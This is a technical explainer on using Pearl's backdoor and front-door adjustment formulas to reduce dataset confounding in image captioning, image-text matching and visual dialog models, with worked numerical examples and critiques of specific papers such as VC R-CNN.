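# Backdoor and front-door adjustment for removing confounding from vision-language models

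## Confounding in vision-language models and the two adjustment formulas

Vision-language models are neural networks that process pictures and text together. Some write captions for photographs, and others match sentences to photographs. They learn to do this from large collections of pictures that people have described, and they also learn which things tend to appear together. *Show, Deconfound and Tell* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. In the training pictures, cake appears next to a fork more often than next to a spoon. For a test picture of cake in a bowl with a spoon beside it, an ordinary captioning network wrote that the cake was on a plate with a fork.

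The error comes from a pattern in the dataset, not from anything in the picture. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from correlations, the cake is called a confounder because it influences both the visual input and the word, and so makes them correlated. Since 2020 researchers have tried to remove this kind of confounding with two formulas, backdoor adjustment and front-door adjustment. Judea Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) presents both in their standard form.

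### The tasks and the scores

Image captioning means writing a sentence about a picture. Image-text matching means finding the right caption for a picture among many candidates, or the right picture for a caption. Most captioning systems of the period used region features instead of raw pixels. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes this design, in which an object detector called Faster R-CNN draws boxes around likely objects and the system represents the image with one vector per box. *Stacked Cross Attention for Image-Text Matching* (2018) uses the same method for matching. Each of its vectors has 2,048 numbers and is an average of the detector's internal features over one box. Liu and colleagues argue that bias enters at this stage, before the captioner produces any words. Forks, for example, lie beside cake so often that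 the detector's vector for a fork comes to resemble one for cake.

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) provides five human captions for each training and validation image, and an evaluation server that scores new captions against human ones. Captioning papers usually report CIDEr as their main score, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced in *CIDEr* (2014). CIDEr breaks each sentence into runs of one to four words. A run gets more weight if it is frequent in the sentence and less if it appears in the captions of many images, so "bald eagle" counts for more than "on a". Each sentence becomes a list of these weights, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the new caption's list and those of the human captions.

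A caption can score well on CIDEr and still name things that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman on a phone, for which a caption that mentioned a nonexistent bench scored 0.87 and another system's caption without the bench scored 0.54. The paper introduces CHAIR to measure such errors. CHs is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHi is the share of all object mentions that refer to absent objects. To identify absent objects, the researchers map words onto 80 MS-COCO object classes and check these against both the annotated outlines in the image and the human captions. On the usual test set, the captioners they tested mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions. Training the TopDown model directly for CIDEr raised its CIDEr from 107.6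 to 117.2 (papers usually multiply the score by 100), but also raised its CHs from 8.4% to 13.6%.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, applying it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, or word pieces. A long description has far more room for a mistake than a single sentence, so CHAIR scores for the two are not comparable. Image-text matching is usually scored by rSum, which adds recall at 1, 5 and 10 for image-to-text search to the same three figures for text-to-image search. Each recall figure is the percentage of queries whose correct answer is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, so rSum is at most 600.

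Rohrbach and colleagues also found evidence that learned word associations cause many of these errors. One model's caption included broccoli and a fork on a plate that had no fork. A classifier given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl. TopDown's CHs rose from 8.4 to 11.3 when tested on object pairs that had never occurred together in its training captions.

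### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. In the cake example, let X be the visual input, Y the word, and Z the food in the scene. A captioner should learn the effect X → Y. If Z has arrows to both X and Y, it is a confounder, and X and Y will correlate even if neither causes the other. The path X ← Z → Y is called a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow pointing into X. It contributes to the correlation between X and Y but is not part of X's effect on Y.

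Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, use ice cream to explain the difference between seeing and doing. Ice cream sales and crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Crime is therefore lower on days with low sales, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate. Looking only at low-sales days is conditioning, P(Y | X = x), which narrows the data to the cases where X happened to equal x. Closing the shops is intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)), which describes a population in which something has forced X to equal x. On the graph, do(X) deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows in place, which cuts the backdoor path at its first arrow.

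### Backdoor adjustment

Suppose the data record Z. By the ordinary rules of probability, what a model learns when it fits the data is

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X).

The sum runs over the values of Z, here the possible foods. Confounding enters through the weight P(z | X). If cake nearly always accompanies a certain kind of input, the captions of cake pictures dominate what the model learns about that input. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) describes the same mechanism in a large multimodal model, a language model that also receives image features. In its example, tables appear with chairs much more often than with toasters, so pictures with chairs dominate what the model learns about tables.

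To find P(Y | do(X)), write the same sum for the graph with the arrow Z → X removed. Three facts simplify it. Nothing now connects Z to X except through Y, so Z is independent of X and its weight becomes P(z) in the cut graph. Removing the arrow does not alter how Z itself comes about, so P(z) is the same as before. And Y still responds to X and Z in the same way, so P(Y | X, z) is also the same as before. The result is the backdoor adjustment formula:

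P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

Only the weight has changed, from P(z | X) to P(z).

Some invented numbers make the size of the change visible. Let x be a half-hidden piece of cutlery, and let the food be either cake or soup. Captions say "fork" with probability 0.9 when the food is cake and 0.2 when it is soup. Cake accompanies this kind of cutlery 80% of the time, but makes up only half of all pictures. Then

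- observed: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- adjusted: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Adjustment lowers the probability of "fork" because it no longer gives cake extra weight. It weights each food by P(z), the food's share of all pictures, which need not be equal across foods. If cake made up only a tenth of all pictures, the adjusted figure would be 0.27. For pictures that resemble the training set, 0.76 is right by construction and is a better forecast than 0.55. The adjusted figure is how often the caption would say "fork" if the foods appeared with this cutlery in the same proportions as in all pictures.

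Pearl gives two conditions for the formula: no variable in Z may be an effect of X, even an indirect one, and Z must block every backdoor path from X to Y. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it, but holding a common effect fixed can open a path that carried no correlation before, so adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate the first condition with a drug that changes blood pressure, where an analyst who adjusts for blood pressure measured after treatment gets the drug's effect wrong. A food label that a network infers from the image raises a similar worry, since the network computes it from X.

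The adjustment also requires every value of z to occur sometimes with x, a condition that proofs often mention only in passing. This condition is hard to satisfy with images. Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) note in *Deconfounded Image Captioning* that when an image contains an apple, a good pretrained network assigns P(apple | image) a value close to 1. But the adjusted sum also needs P(caption | image, banana) for the same image, and the data contain almost no examples from which to estimate it. The network therefore has to extrapolate. In practice it does this using a confounder dictionary, which is a table of vectors representing the values of z, and an approximation called the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM).

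### Front-door adjustment

The backdoor formula is of no use if nobody has recorded the confounder. Yang and colleagues hold that this is the normal situation in captioning. For them the confounder is the dataset on which someone pretrained the visual network, and captioning researchers who download that network often have no access to the data. Front-door adjustment uses a mediator M instead, a variable on the path X → M → Y. It requires that

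1. M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so that X affects Y only through M;
2. no open backdoor path leads from X to M;
3. X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

Call the unrecorded confounder U. The derivation applies backdoor reasoning twice. For the step from X to M, the second condition means there is nothing to adjust for, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). The step from M to Y does have a backdoor path, M ← X ← U → Y, but it passes through X, and X is in the data. Adjusting for X gives P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′). Chaining the two steps produces the front-door formula:

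P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The inner sum runs over all values x′ of X, including those not observed in the given case. The formula no longer contains U.

As an example, let X, M and Y each be 0 or 1, with X = 1 with probability 0.5. All the figures in the table are probabilities.

| m | P(m given x = 1) | P(y = 1 given m, x = 1) | P(y = 1 given m, x = 0) | Average over x′ |
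|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Among cases with x = 1, the observed probability of y = 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. The front-door formula replaces the x = 1 column with the row averages and gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. The results differ because, even with M fixed, y = 1 is 20 percentage points more likely when x = 1, as the two middle columns show. X affects Y only through M, so this gap can only come from U, which is correlated with X, and averaging over x′ removes it.

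Front-door adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell invented a deliberately absurd dataset of 800,000 people in which about 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so smoking looks protective. An unrecorded gene may influence both smoking and cancer, and tar in the lungs is the mediator. Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and it raises the cancer rate by 5 percentage points within each group. The formula gives a cancer rate of about 55% if everyone smoked and 50% if nobody did, which means that smoking is harmful if the assumed causal graph is right.

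### Which formula, and on what assumptions

The survey *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of using backdoor adjustment if the confounder is available and front-door adjustment if it is not. Captioning research follows this rule less neatly, because whether a confounder counts as available depends partly on how much one trusts an approximation of it. Liu and colleagues object that the whole-dataset confounder of Yang and colleagues is hard to divide into values, so they split it into a visual and a linguistic part, which lets them use the simpler backdoor formula. But they describe both parts as unobserved and build dictionaries to approximate them. *Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference* (2024) makes a similar split for matching.

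Neither formula tests whether its graph is correct. Pearl states that the method takes the assumptions in a diagram as given and works out whether they suffice to compute the effect. Backdoor adjustment can therefore go wrong when Z omits a common cause. For example, if the type of restaurant influences both the look of the cutlery and the wording of the caption, a Z that contains only foods leaves a backdoor path open. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a test for such unmeasured confounders, but it needs a randomized trial alongside the observational data. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that even with a trial, no non-trivial test exists for the complete absence of unmeasured confounding. Captioning datasets have no such trial, because nobody randomly assigned which images contain forks, and a better test score can't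 substitute for the missing trial.

The front-door assumptions are no easier to verify. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, note that the front-door graph places no restriction on the joint distribution of X, M and Y, so data on those three variables alone can never refute it. Their test needs a fourth "anchor" variable that is related to X but is not an effect of it, and it assumes that separate influences do not happen to cancel out.

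Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, show that the second and third front-door conditions can fail in some graphs without invalidating the formula, but the first is indispensable. If any directed path from X to Y bypasses M, the formula is wrong for some distribution consistent with the graph. A captioner has such a path if its decoder reads the image features directly as well as through the mediator. If M has no connection to X or Y, the formula returns P(y), as though X had no effect. The formula also requires every value of M to occur with every value of X, but a mediator that the network computes as a fixed function of the image takes only one value per image.

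Even the basic arrows are open to argument. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, consider whether pixels cause labels or the reverse, and adopt the view that pixels cause human annotators to label an image in a certain way. This supports the arrow from image to caption but makes the arrow from confounder to caption harder to defend. An annotator who writes from the photograph alone learns about the cake from the pixels. If X is the whole image, the cake affects the caption through X, and there may be no backdoor path to close. The arrow is more plausible when X is a single region feature, because the rest of the picture then influences the annotator without passing through X. Yang and colleagues instead justify the arrow by arguing that pretraining shapes the image features and that the captioner learns to turn the concepts it inherits from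 pretraining into words. Their graph is therefore mainly a claim about how a trained network produces captions, rather than how people wrote the original ones.

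## How the adjustment formula becomes a network layer

The backdoor formula averages P(Y | X, z) over every value z of the confounder. If X, Y and z are all object labels, one can compute this average by counting images. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) did this for the 80 object classes of MS-COCO as a first experiment. A captioning model works with vectors instead, and would have to run once for every z to predict each word.

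Researchers have settled on a shortcut that needs only one run. They store one vector for each value of z in a confounder dictionary and write P(Y | X, z) as the output of a softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. They then move the average inside the softmax and compute it by attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network calculates itself. The dictionary and the move inside the softmax make the result somewhat less accurate. The attention weights cause a more serious problem because they usually depend on the input.

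### Building the dictionary

Wang and colleagues build their dictionary by running a pretrained detector on every labelled box in MS-COCO and averaging the region features of each class. The row for cake is the mean vector of all cake boxes, and it stays fixed during training. Yang and colleagues use word embeddings of the same 80 classes when they test a backdoor version of their captioner. They compress the visual features of a whole training set into a smaller number of typical vectors. Liu and colleagues' survey of trustworthy machine learning describes systems that average only the background around each class, because a plain class average mixes the features that identify an object with those that accompany it.

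Object classes are only stand-ins for the confounders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the real confounders include colours, attributes and types of scene. They treat objects as partly observed effects of these, so that a toaster and a refrigerator suggest a kitchen. Adjusting for a stand-in removes confounding only to the extent that it varies with the real confounder.

Adjusting for the wrong variables can give a worse estimate than not adjusting at all, as Gultchin, Kusner and colleagues (2020) warn in *Differentiable Causal Backdoor Discovery*. Their method looks for a valid set of variables using an auxiliary variable W that comes before X and Y. W must be associated with Y when only the set is held fixed, but independent of Y when X is held fixed as well. The rows of a confounder dictionary come from the detector's list of classes, which wasn't designed with such a test in mind.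 Wang and colleagues did use a learned test of causal direction to screen their training samples for common effects, but this barely changed their scores.

### Moving the average inside the softmax

For a given input x, let s_c(z) be the network's score for word c when the confounder has the value z. The softmax gives

p_c(z) = exp(s_c(z)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(z)),

where j runs over all the words. Backdoor adjustment needs Σ_z P(z) p_c(z), which is an ordinary weighted average of these probabilities. The normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM) uses a different kind of average. It raises each probability to the power P(z) and multiplies the results:

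Π_z p_c(z)^P(z) = exp(Σ_z P(z) s_c(z)) / Π_z [Σ_j exp(s_j(z))]^P(z).

The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when one rescales the products to sum to 1. This leaves

exp(E[s_c]) / Σ_j exp(E[s_j]),

where E[s_c] = Σ_z P(z) s_c(z) is the average score. The result is a single softmax of averaged scores. Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019) derive it this way in the supplement to *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, and take the approximation from earlier work on attention and dropout. The algebra is exact, so the only error comes from using a geometric mean in place of an arithmetic one.

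In the fork example, the probability of "fork" was 0.9 with cake and 0.2 with soup. With equal weights, NWGM takes the geometric means, which are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 for "fork" and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283 for any other word. Rescaling gives 0.424 / (0.424 + 0.283) = 0.60, compared with the exact adjusted value of 0.55.

An error of 0.05 is tolerable, but the error grows when the predicted probability for one value of z is close to 1. If 99.9% of captions for cake pictures included "fork", the exact value would be 0.60, but NWGM would give 0.94. Scores increase without limit as a probability approaches 1, so one very high probability can dominate the average.

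A further step replaces the average of the scores with the score of the average vector, so the network processes only one vector. This is exact if the last layer is linear. Wang and colleagues therefore use scores of the form W₁x + W₂z, where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and z has first passed through an attention step. Yang and colleagues take the same step with a nonlinear layer, either recurrent or gated. They acknowledge the mismatch but reply that bias still fell and performance improved.

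### Why the average is a constant

With a linear last layer and the weights P(z), the network computes

softmax(W₁x + W₂z̄), where z̄ = Σ_z P(z) z.

Because z̄ does not depend on the image, W₂z̄ is a fixed list of numbers, one for each word, which the network adds to the scores of every image. Ordinary output layers already have such a list, the bias term, so the adjusted network can compute exactly the same functions as an unadjusted one. Letting x and z multiply each other would not help, because averaging over P(z) would then only rescale x by fixed amounts, which W₁ can already do.

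Training adds another problem, because the network layer merges two stages of backdoor adjustment that are separate in statistics. An analyst first estimates P(Y | X, z) from cases where z is recorded, and then averages the estimates with the weights P(z). The layer outputs only the average, and nothing in the training ties the score for "cake" to pictures that contain cake. The last step in Liu and colleagues' general recipe is to fit the whole network to the observed examples by maximum likelihood. For the half-hidden cutlery, the likelihood is highest when the output is 0.76, the confounded frequency in the data. A sufficiently flexible network will move towards 0.76 whether or not its layers came from a causal formula.

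### Weights that depend on the input

The paper on the captioner in the cake-and-spoon example gives two reasons for making z conditional on x. The average would otherwise degrade to a constant vector, and conditioning increases the model's representation power. The captioner's detector weights each dictionary row by the probability that a pretrained classifier assigns to that row's class for the given region. This weight estimates P(z | x), up to a constant factor.

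This brings back the dependence that the do-operator removes. With the fork example's observed weights of 0.8 for cake and 0.2 for soup, an ordinary average returns the unadjusted 0.76. NWGM with the same weights gives 0.81, so the supposedly adjusted value lies further from 0.55 than the value with no adjustment at all. (A trained network would not stay at 0.81, since training would change the scores to fit the data.)

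Greater representation power is a plausible reason for better captions. An average of the class features, weighted by how much the input resembles each class, acts as a soft label for the region, which is useful for captioning. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, the attention version scored 131.6 on CIDEr, against 128.9 for a plain average with P(z) counted from the dataset. This fits the stated reason but is poor evidence for the adjustment, since the version that followed the formula more closely scored lower.

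The notation of some papers suggests a better defence. Liu and colleagues write the averaged confounder as

Σ_j α(x, z_j) P(z_j) z_j,

where α(x, z_j) represents the probability that x belongs with the confounder value z_j. On this reading α is part of the model of P(Y | X, z), and P(z) still does the averaging, as the formula demands. The network may need some such term if the same confounder affects different inputs differently. Wang and colleagues also keep P(z) outside and place the attention scores inside the function that they average.

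But many systems assume that P(z) is uniform. It is then a constant that can be absorbed into W₂, leaving a sum weighted by α alone. If α estimates P(z | x), the layer performs the same calculation under either description. Confirming the favourable description would require separate estimates of P(Y | X, z), which the training never produces. Liu and colleagues report that some systems set α to 1, which gives the constant vector again.

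The learned weights can also be very uneven. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the row for stop signs receives 0.97 of the attention, whereas a uniform P(z) over 80 classes would give it 0.0125. Their weights depend on the region whose class the network predicts, so the outcome's own features affect how much each confounder counts. They justify this by the intuition that features of Y should inform a prediction about Y, but the backdoor formula weights confounders by P(z), which does not depend on Y.

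### The visual dialog paper and its graph

Both the learned dictionary and the conditional weight appear in the 2019 paper by Qi and colleagues. In visual dialog, a program receives an image, the earlier questions and answers about it, and a new question. It then ranks 100 candidate answers. Qi and colleagues argue that the people who produced the dialogues had preferences, for instance for "Yes, he is" over a plain "Yes". This unrecorded preference U influenced both the question Q and the answer A. Their graph also has an arrow from the dialogue history H to U, because people form such preferences after reading the history. Intervening on question, history and image I together gives

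P(A | do(Q, H, I)) = Σ_u P(A | Q, H, I, u) P(u | H).

Here the graph does justify a weight conditional on the history. Intervening on the history H removes the arrows into H but keeps H → U, so the history still affects the preference U. The question and the image have no causal path to U, so the weight does not depend on them. One of Qi and colleagues' approximations nevertheless estimates the weight from the type of question, such as "what color". They concede that this undermines the adjustment, because the weight must not depend on the question Q, but defend it on the grounds that the type consists only of the question's first few words.

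Later systems kept the conditional weight P(z | x) but not the arrow from X to Z that had justified it. In the usual captioning graph, the arrow runs from Z to X, so P(z | x) is the wrong weight under do(X). Reversing the arrow would make the weight correct, but Z would then be a mediator, the sum would equal the ordinary P(Y | X), and there would be nothing to adjust for.

Even in visual dialog, the arrow from H to U is open to doubt. Qi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a user's preference, for example for long answers, stays the same through all ten rounds of a dialogue. If so, the preference also shaped the earlier answers that make up H. It would then be a cause of the history, and its proper weight would be P(u).

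The dictionary has 100 rows of 512 numbers. It starts as the features of the 100 most popular answers and changes during training. Attention from the encoded history sets the weight of each row. The main score, NDCG, is high when all the answers people rated as relevant rank near the top. The table gives validation results for the simplest of the four base models.

| Version | Trained on human relevance ratings | NDCG (%) |
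|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 57.21 |
| Weights from question type | no | 58.97 |
| Plain regression onto the ratings | yes | 67.82 |
| Ranking loss on the ratings | yes | 72.36 |
| Dictionary with ranking loss | yes | 72.65 |

Most of the gain comes from training on the ratings, which are the same kind of data used to compute NDCG. Qi and colleagues count the ranking loss as a form of adjustment too, in which candidate answers stand in for u and the ratings for P(u | H). Plain regression, which they do not count as adjustment, accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement. Adding the dictionary to the ranking loss raises NDCG by 0.29 points. Between the baseline and the model with the dictionary, the mean reciprocal rank of the one answer that a person actually gave fell from 64.33% to 50.18%. Qi and colleagues consider that measure unsuitable because it penalises other answers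 that are just as good.

The paper's other principle is to stop feeding the history directly to the part of the network that chooses the answer. This change raised the same baseline from 57.21 to 61.88 without any dictionary or ratings. The gain comes from a causal argument about which inputs a model should have and does not depend on any of the approximations above.

### The argument that attention performs the adjustment

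In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prove that attention and backdoor adjustment are equivalent. They study detectors that are trained on driving scenes in clear daylight but must also work in fog, rain and darkness. They add learned vectors called visual prompts to a frozen network and let the image features attend to them (cross-attention).

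The argument supposes that each prompt j comes to stand for one confounder value z_j. The attention weight for image feature x_i then approximates P(z_j | x_i), and the vector that the prompt contributes approximates f(x_i, z_j), the network's output for that combination. Adding up gives

Σ_j P(z_j | x_i) f(x_i, z_j).

This is the observational sum, which weights each z by P(z|x) instead of P(z). Li and colleagues state that it becomes the adjusted sum if Z is independent of X, or if the prompts learn to capture P(z). But if Z were independent of X, there would be no confounding to remove. Under the second condition, the weights would no longer depend on the image. Each prompt's vector is computed from the prompt alone, so the layer would add the same constant vector for every image.

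Li and colleagues then use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength. They assume that causal signals form the few strongest patterns in the attention matrix and that spurious correlations form the weak ones. On that assumption, suppressing the weak patterns amounts to an intervention.

Their own experiment casts doubt on this. They built training sets in which between 75% and 90% of the trucks were white. As the share rose, accuracy for trucks went up by 4.2% on test pictures with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones. A correlation that affects the detector this much is unlikely to be one of its weaker patterns. Filtering by strength may make a detector more robust by removing noise, but it does not distinguish causes from reliable coincidences.

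Researchers disagree about what attention does in causal terms. Yang and colleagues describe ordinary attention as a partial adjustment because it averages over only the concepts in the given image. Wang and colleagues hold that self-attention, in which the regions of one image attend to each other, implicitly applies P(Y | X) and so contradicts causal intervention. They removed a self-attention module from one captioner before adding their own features, but they also use attention to compute their dictionary weights. Unlike self-attention, their dictionary has rows drawn from the whole dataset, so it can introduce objects that are absent from the image. To count as backdoor adjustment, it would also have to introduce them in the proportions P(z).

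### The choice of treatment variable

In causal inference, the variable on which one intervenes is called the treatment. The systems discussed so far make different choices.

| System | Treatment X | Outcome Y | Confounder | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | question, history and image | answer | user preference | history |
| Wang and colleagues | one region | class of another region | other objects | the other region |
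| Yang and colleagues, backdoor version | whole image | next word | concepts from pretraining | decoder state |
| Li and colleagues | image features | detected objects | directions learned by prompts | image features |

The whole image is the hardest choice to defend, because a confounder would have to influence the annotators' wording by some route other than the picture. This may happen if, for example, the photographer and the annotator share a culture that affects both what people photograph and how they describe it. But a dictionary of averaged object features, such as those for cakes and forks, does not represent cultural influences like this.

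Yang and colleagues avoid the annotator by naming the pretraining dataset as the confounder, but that dataset is the same for every image given to the captioner, so it cannot make features and words vary together. The concepts that their formula sums over do vary from image to image. However, the pretrained network computes each image's concept from the image itself, so the concept is an effect of X, and Pearl's first condition excludes effects of X from the adjustment.

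Liu and colleagues notice a related shift across the field. In the main graph of their survey, a scene's content causes the pixels. Papers that use adjustment implicitly reverse this arrow and treat content as information decoded from the pixels. The reversal is convenient because researchers no longer have to model how scenes produce images, but they must then explain why the confounder is not also decoded from the pixels.

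The intervention has a clearer meaning when the treatment is a single region. Wang and colleagues describe it as taking objects from other photographs, placing them around a toilet, for example, and checking whether a person is still likely to be there. They regard both X → Y and Y → X as meaningful, although a causal graph without loops can contain only one of them. Their intervention also concerns which objects occur together, not which words a captioner chooses. A captioner that uses the resulting features still learns from whole images and their captions in the ordinary way, so any confounding at that stage remains.

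### Combinations missing from the data

Even with the right graph and weights, the formula requires overlap, meaning that every z sometimes occurs with x. An image that almost determines z, like Yang and colleagues' apple, nearly violates this condition.

In the fork example, let x now be a whole picture in which the food is plainly cake. P(fork | x, cake) is 0.9 in the data. The data contain no picture identical to x except with soup in place of cake, so P(fork | x, soup) could be anything from 0 to 1. The adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 plus half of that unknown number, so it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. More captions of the same kind of picture would not narrow the range.

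A linear layer returns a single number, but only by assumption. With scores of the form W₁x + W₂z, changing cake to soup shifts the score for "fork" by the same amount in every picture, so the network can estimate the shift from other pictures and apply it to this one. The assumption may be reasonable for similar table scenes, but it is harder to believe for a vector that represents a banana in a picture of a street.

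Using regions as treatments eases the difficulty, since forks appear beside both cake and soup, but rare pairs remain a problem. Wang and colleagues point out that toilets often appear with sinks but seldom with chairs, so any estimate for a toilet beside a chair is based on few pictures.

Liu and colleagues discuss inverse probability weighting as an alternative when some combinations are scarce. It weights each example by 1 / P(x | z), so unusual combinations count for more. But if a combination never occurs, there is no example to weight, and if it occurs only a few times, those few examples can determine the result.

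Weights that depend on the input make the missing combinations seem like less of a problem. When P(cake | x) is close to 1, almost all the weight falls on the one combination the data contain. The sum is then nearly equal to P(fork | x, cake), which for such a picture is nearly P(fork | x), the quantity the adjustment was meant to replace.

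## Visual Commonsense R-CNN: region features trained by backdoor adjustment (2020)

Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of average object features for Visual Commonsense R-CNN (VC R-CNN), an object detector with an extra training task. VC R-CNN applies backdoor adjustment only in that task. It produces a new vector for each region of an image, which researchers can add to the features their captioning or question-answering models already use.

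The idea comes from language research, where a network learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Applied to images, the method would learn a vector for each region by predicting the objects around it, but earlier attempts had helped little with captioning and similar tasks. Wang and colleagues blame confounding. If keyboards and mice appear with tables more often than with anything else, a network will attribute the link between keyboards and mice to the table, when it exists because both are parts of a computer.

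### The two predictors

Training uses the boxes that human annotators drew in MS-COCO and excludes images with only one box. A standard image network, ResNet-101, turns each box into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Two small classifiers take these vectors as input. The self predictor predicts the object in the region itself, as any detector does. The context predictor uses the vector x of one region to predict the object in another region Y of the same image.

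The context predictor is where the backdoor formula comes in. It scores the 80 classes from x and the confounder dictionary, using NWGM. For a region with K others around it, the training loss is

L = −log p(class of X) + (1/K) Σ_i −log p_i(class of Y_i).

Dividing by K keeps the context task from outweighing the self predictor in crowded pictures. After training, Wang and colleagues keep only the region vector and append it to the usual 2,048 numbers, so the captioner receives 3,072 numbers per region. The interventional object detector of 2022 simplified the design by giving the dictionary to the predictor of a region's own class.

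The dictionary weights depend on the vector of Y, and the dictionary has a row for every class, including the correct one, so the weights can reveal the answer. In Wang and colleagues' example, where X is a person and Y is a sports ball, the row for sports balls receives 0.32 of the attention and the row for baseball gloves 0.55. The network can therefore get part of the answer from the dictionary without using x.

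### The filter for colliders

A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as in X → Z ← Y. Wang and colleagues explain it with Hollywood actors. Suppose talent and beauty are unrelated in the general population, but each helps a person become a celebrity. Among celebrities, the two are negatively correlated, because a celebrity who is not beautiful probably became famous through talent. Adjusting for celebrity would create a false connection between talent and beauty, so a confounder dictionary should contain no colliders.

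To look for them, the researchers used the Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC), which Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*. NCC is a network that takes a scatterplot of two variables and predicts which one is the cause. It is trained on artificial data, where the answer is known, and relies on patterns that causation can leave in the data. For example, random noise may be independent of the cause but not of the effect. On a standard collection of 100 real cause-and-effect pairs, NCC got 79% right.

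VC R-CNN uses NCC in a different setting. A scatterplot has many observations of the same two variables, whereas Wang and colleagues apply NCC directly to the vectors of a region and a dictionary entry. It is unclear what causal relation could be inferred from the numbers in these vectors. They warn of large errors on real visual features and discard only the few training samples that exceed a threshold. Without the filter, the captioning score is 131.5 instead of 131.6. The difference may be small because the dictionary contains few colliders or because the filter misses them.

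### Counting people and toilets

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues counted object labels in MS-COCO and compared P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)) for pairs of classes, using the other classes as z. The probability of a sink given a hair dryer fell because adjustment removed the extra weight on bathroom objects such as towels. Photographs of toilets usually include sinks and, for privacy, seldom include people. The probability of a person given a toilet rose after adjustment because the adjusted sum gives more weight to chairs and handbags, which people use.

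Wang and colleagues read the second result as common sense emerging from biased data, since toilets are for people. Invented numbers suggest another reading. Let z be either a sink or a handbag, and let a person appear in 10% of pictures with a toilet and a sink, but in 90% of those with a toilet and a handbag. If sinks have 95% of the weight beside toilets but only half in general, then

- observed: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14
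- adjusted: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The increase comes entirely from the handbag, so it isn't evidence of what toilets are for. A handbag in a picture usually has an owner nearby, so it is an effect of the person's presence. If toilets also cause people to be present, as the experiment supposes, the handbag is an indirect effect of the toilet, so Pearl's first condition rules out adjusting for it.

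The count has two further problems. The formula requires mutually exclusive values of z, but a picture can contain a sink, a bottle and a chair together. Adjusting for all the objects together would mean treating every combination of them as a separate value, and most combinations never occur. Some single classes also never occur with a toilet, and Wang and colleagues leave these out of their toilet charts.

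In a later paper with the same first author, *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) address both missing combinations and the danger of adjusting for the wrong thing. They note that some combinations, such as a fish in the sky, are hard to find. One remedy is to merge rare backgrounds into larger groups until every class appears in each group. But in their example, all the birds in the sky have their wings spread, so a model that learns to ignore the sky also learns to ignore wings, which help identify birds. A dictionary of whole objects carries the same risk because it is built without distinguishing things that happen to appear with an object from things the object causes.

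### Whether co-occurrence is a causal question

Some objects depend on others. Lopez-Paz and colleagues give the example of a car on a bridge over a river. The car could not be there without the bridge, but the bridge would remain if the car were removed. They define object class A as a cause of class B if removing A would make B disappear in sufficiently more images than the reverse.

This test is harder to apply to a toilet and a person, because the answer depends on how the toilet came to be missing. If someone erased it from a finished photograph, the person would remain. If nobody had ever installed it, the room might have had another use and the person might never have come in. The intervention that Wang and colleagues describe does not settle this, since placing borrowed chairs and handbags around a toilet does not cause a person to be there.

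Many pairs of objects have no effect on each other. A keyboard and a mouse, for example, are on the same desk because somebody set up a computer there. Qi and colleagues show in their supplement that P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y) when X and Y are related only through a common cause. Putting a keyboard on a randomly chosen table would not make a mouse more likely to be there. With perfect adjustment, then, the keyboard's region would not help the context predictor predict the mouse. Yet Wang and colleagues want the features to contain common sense such as the link between keyboard and mouse. They seem to want an association that holds across many scenes, which is a sensible goal but is not the effect of one object on another.

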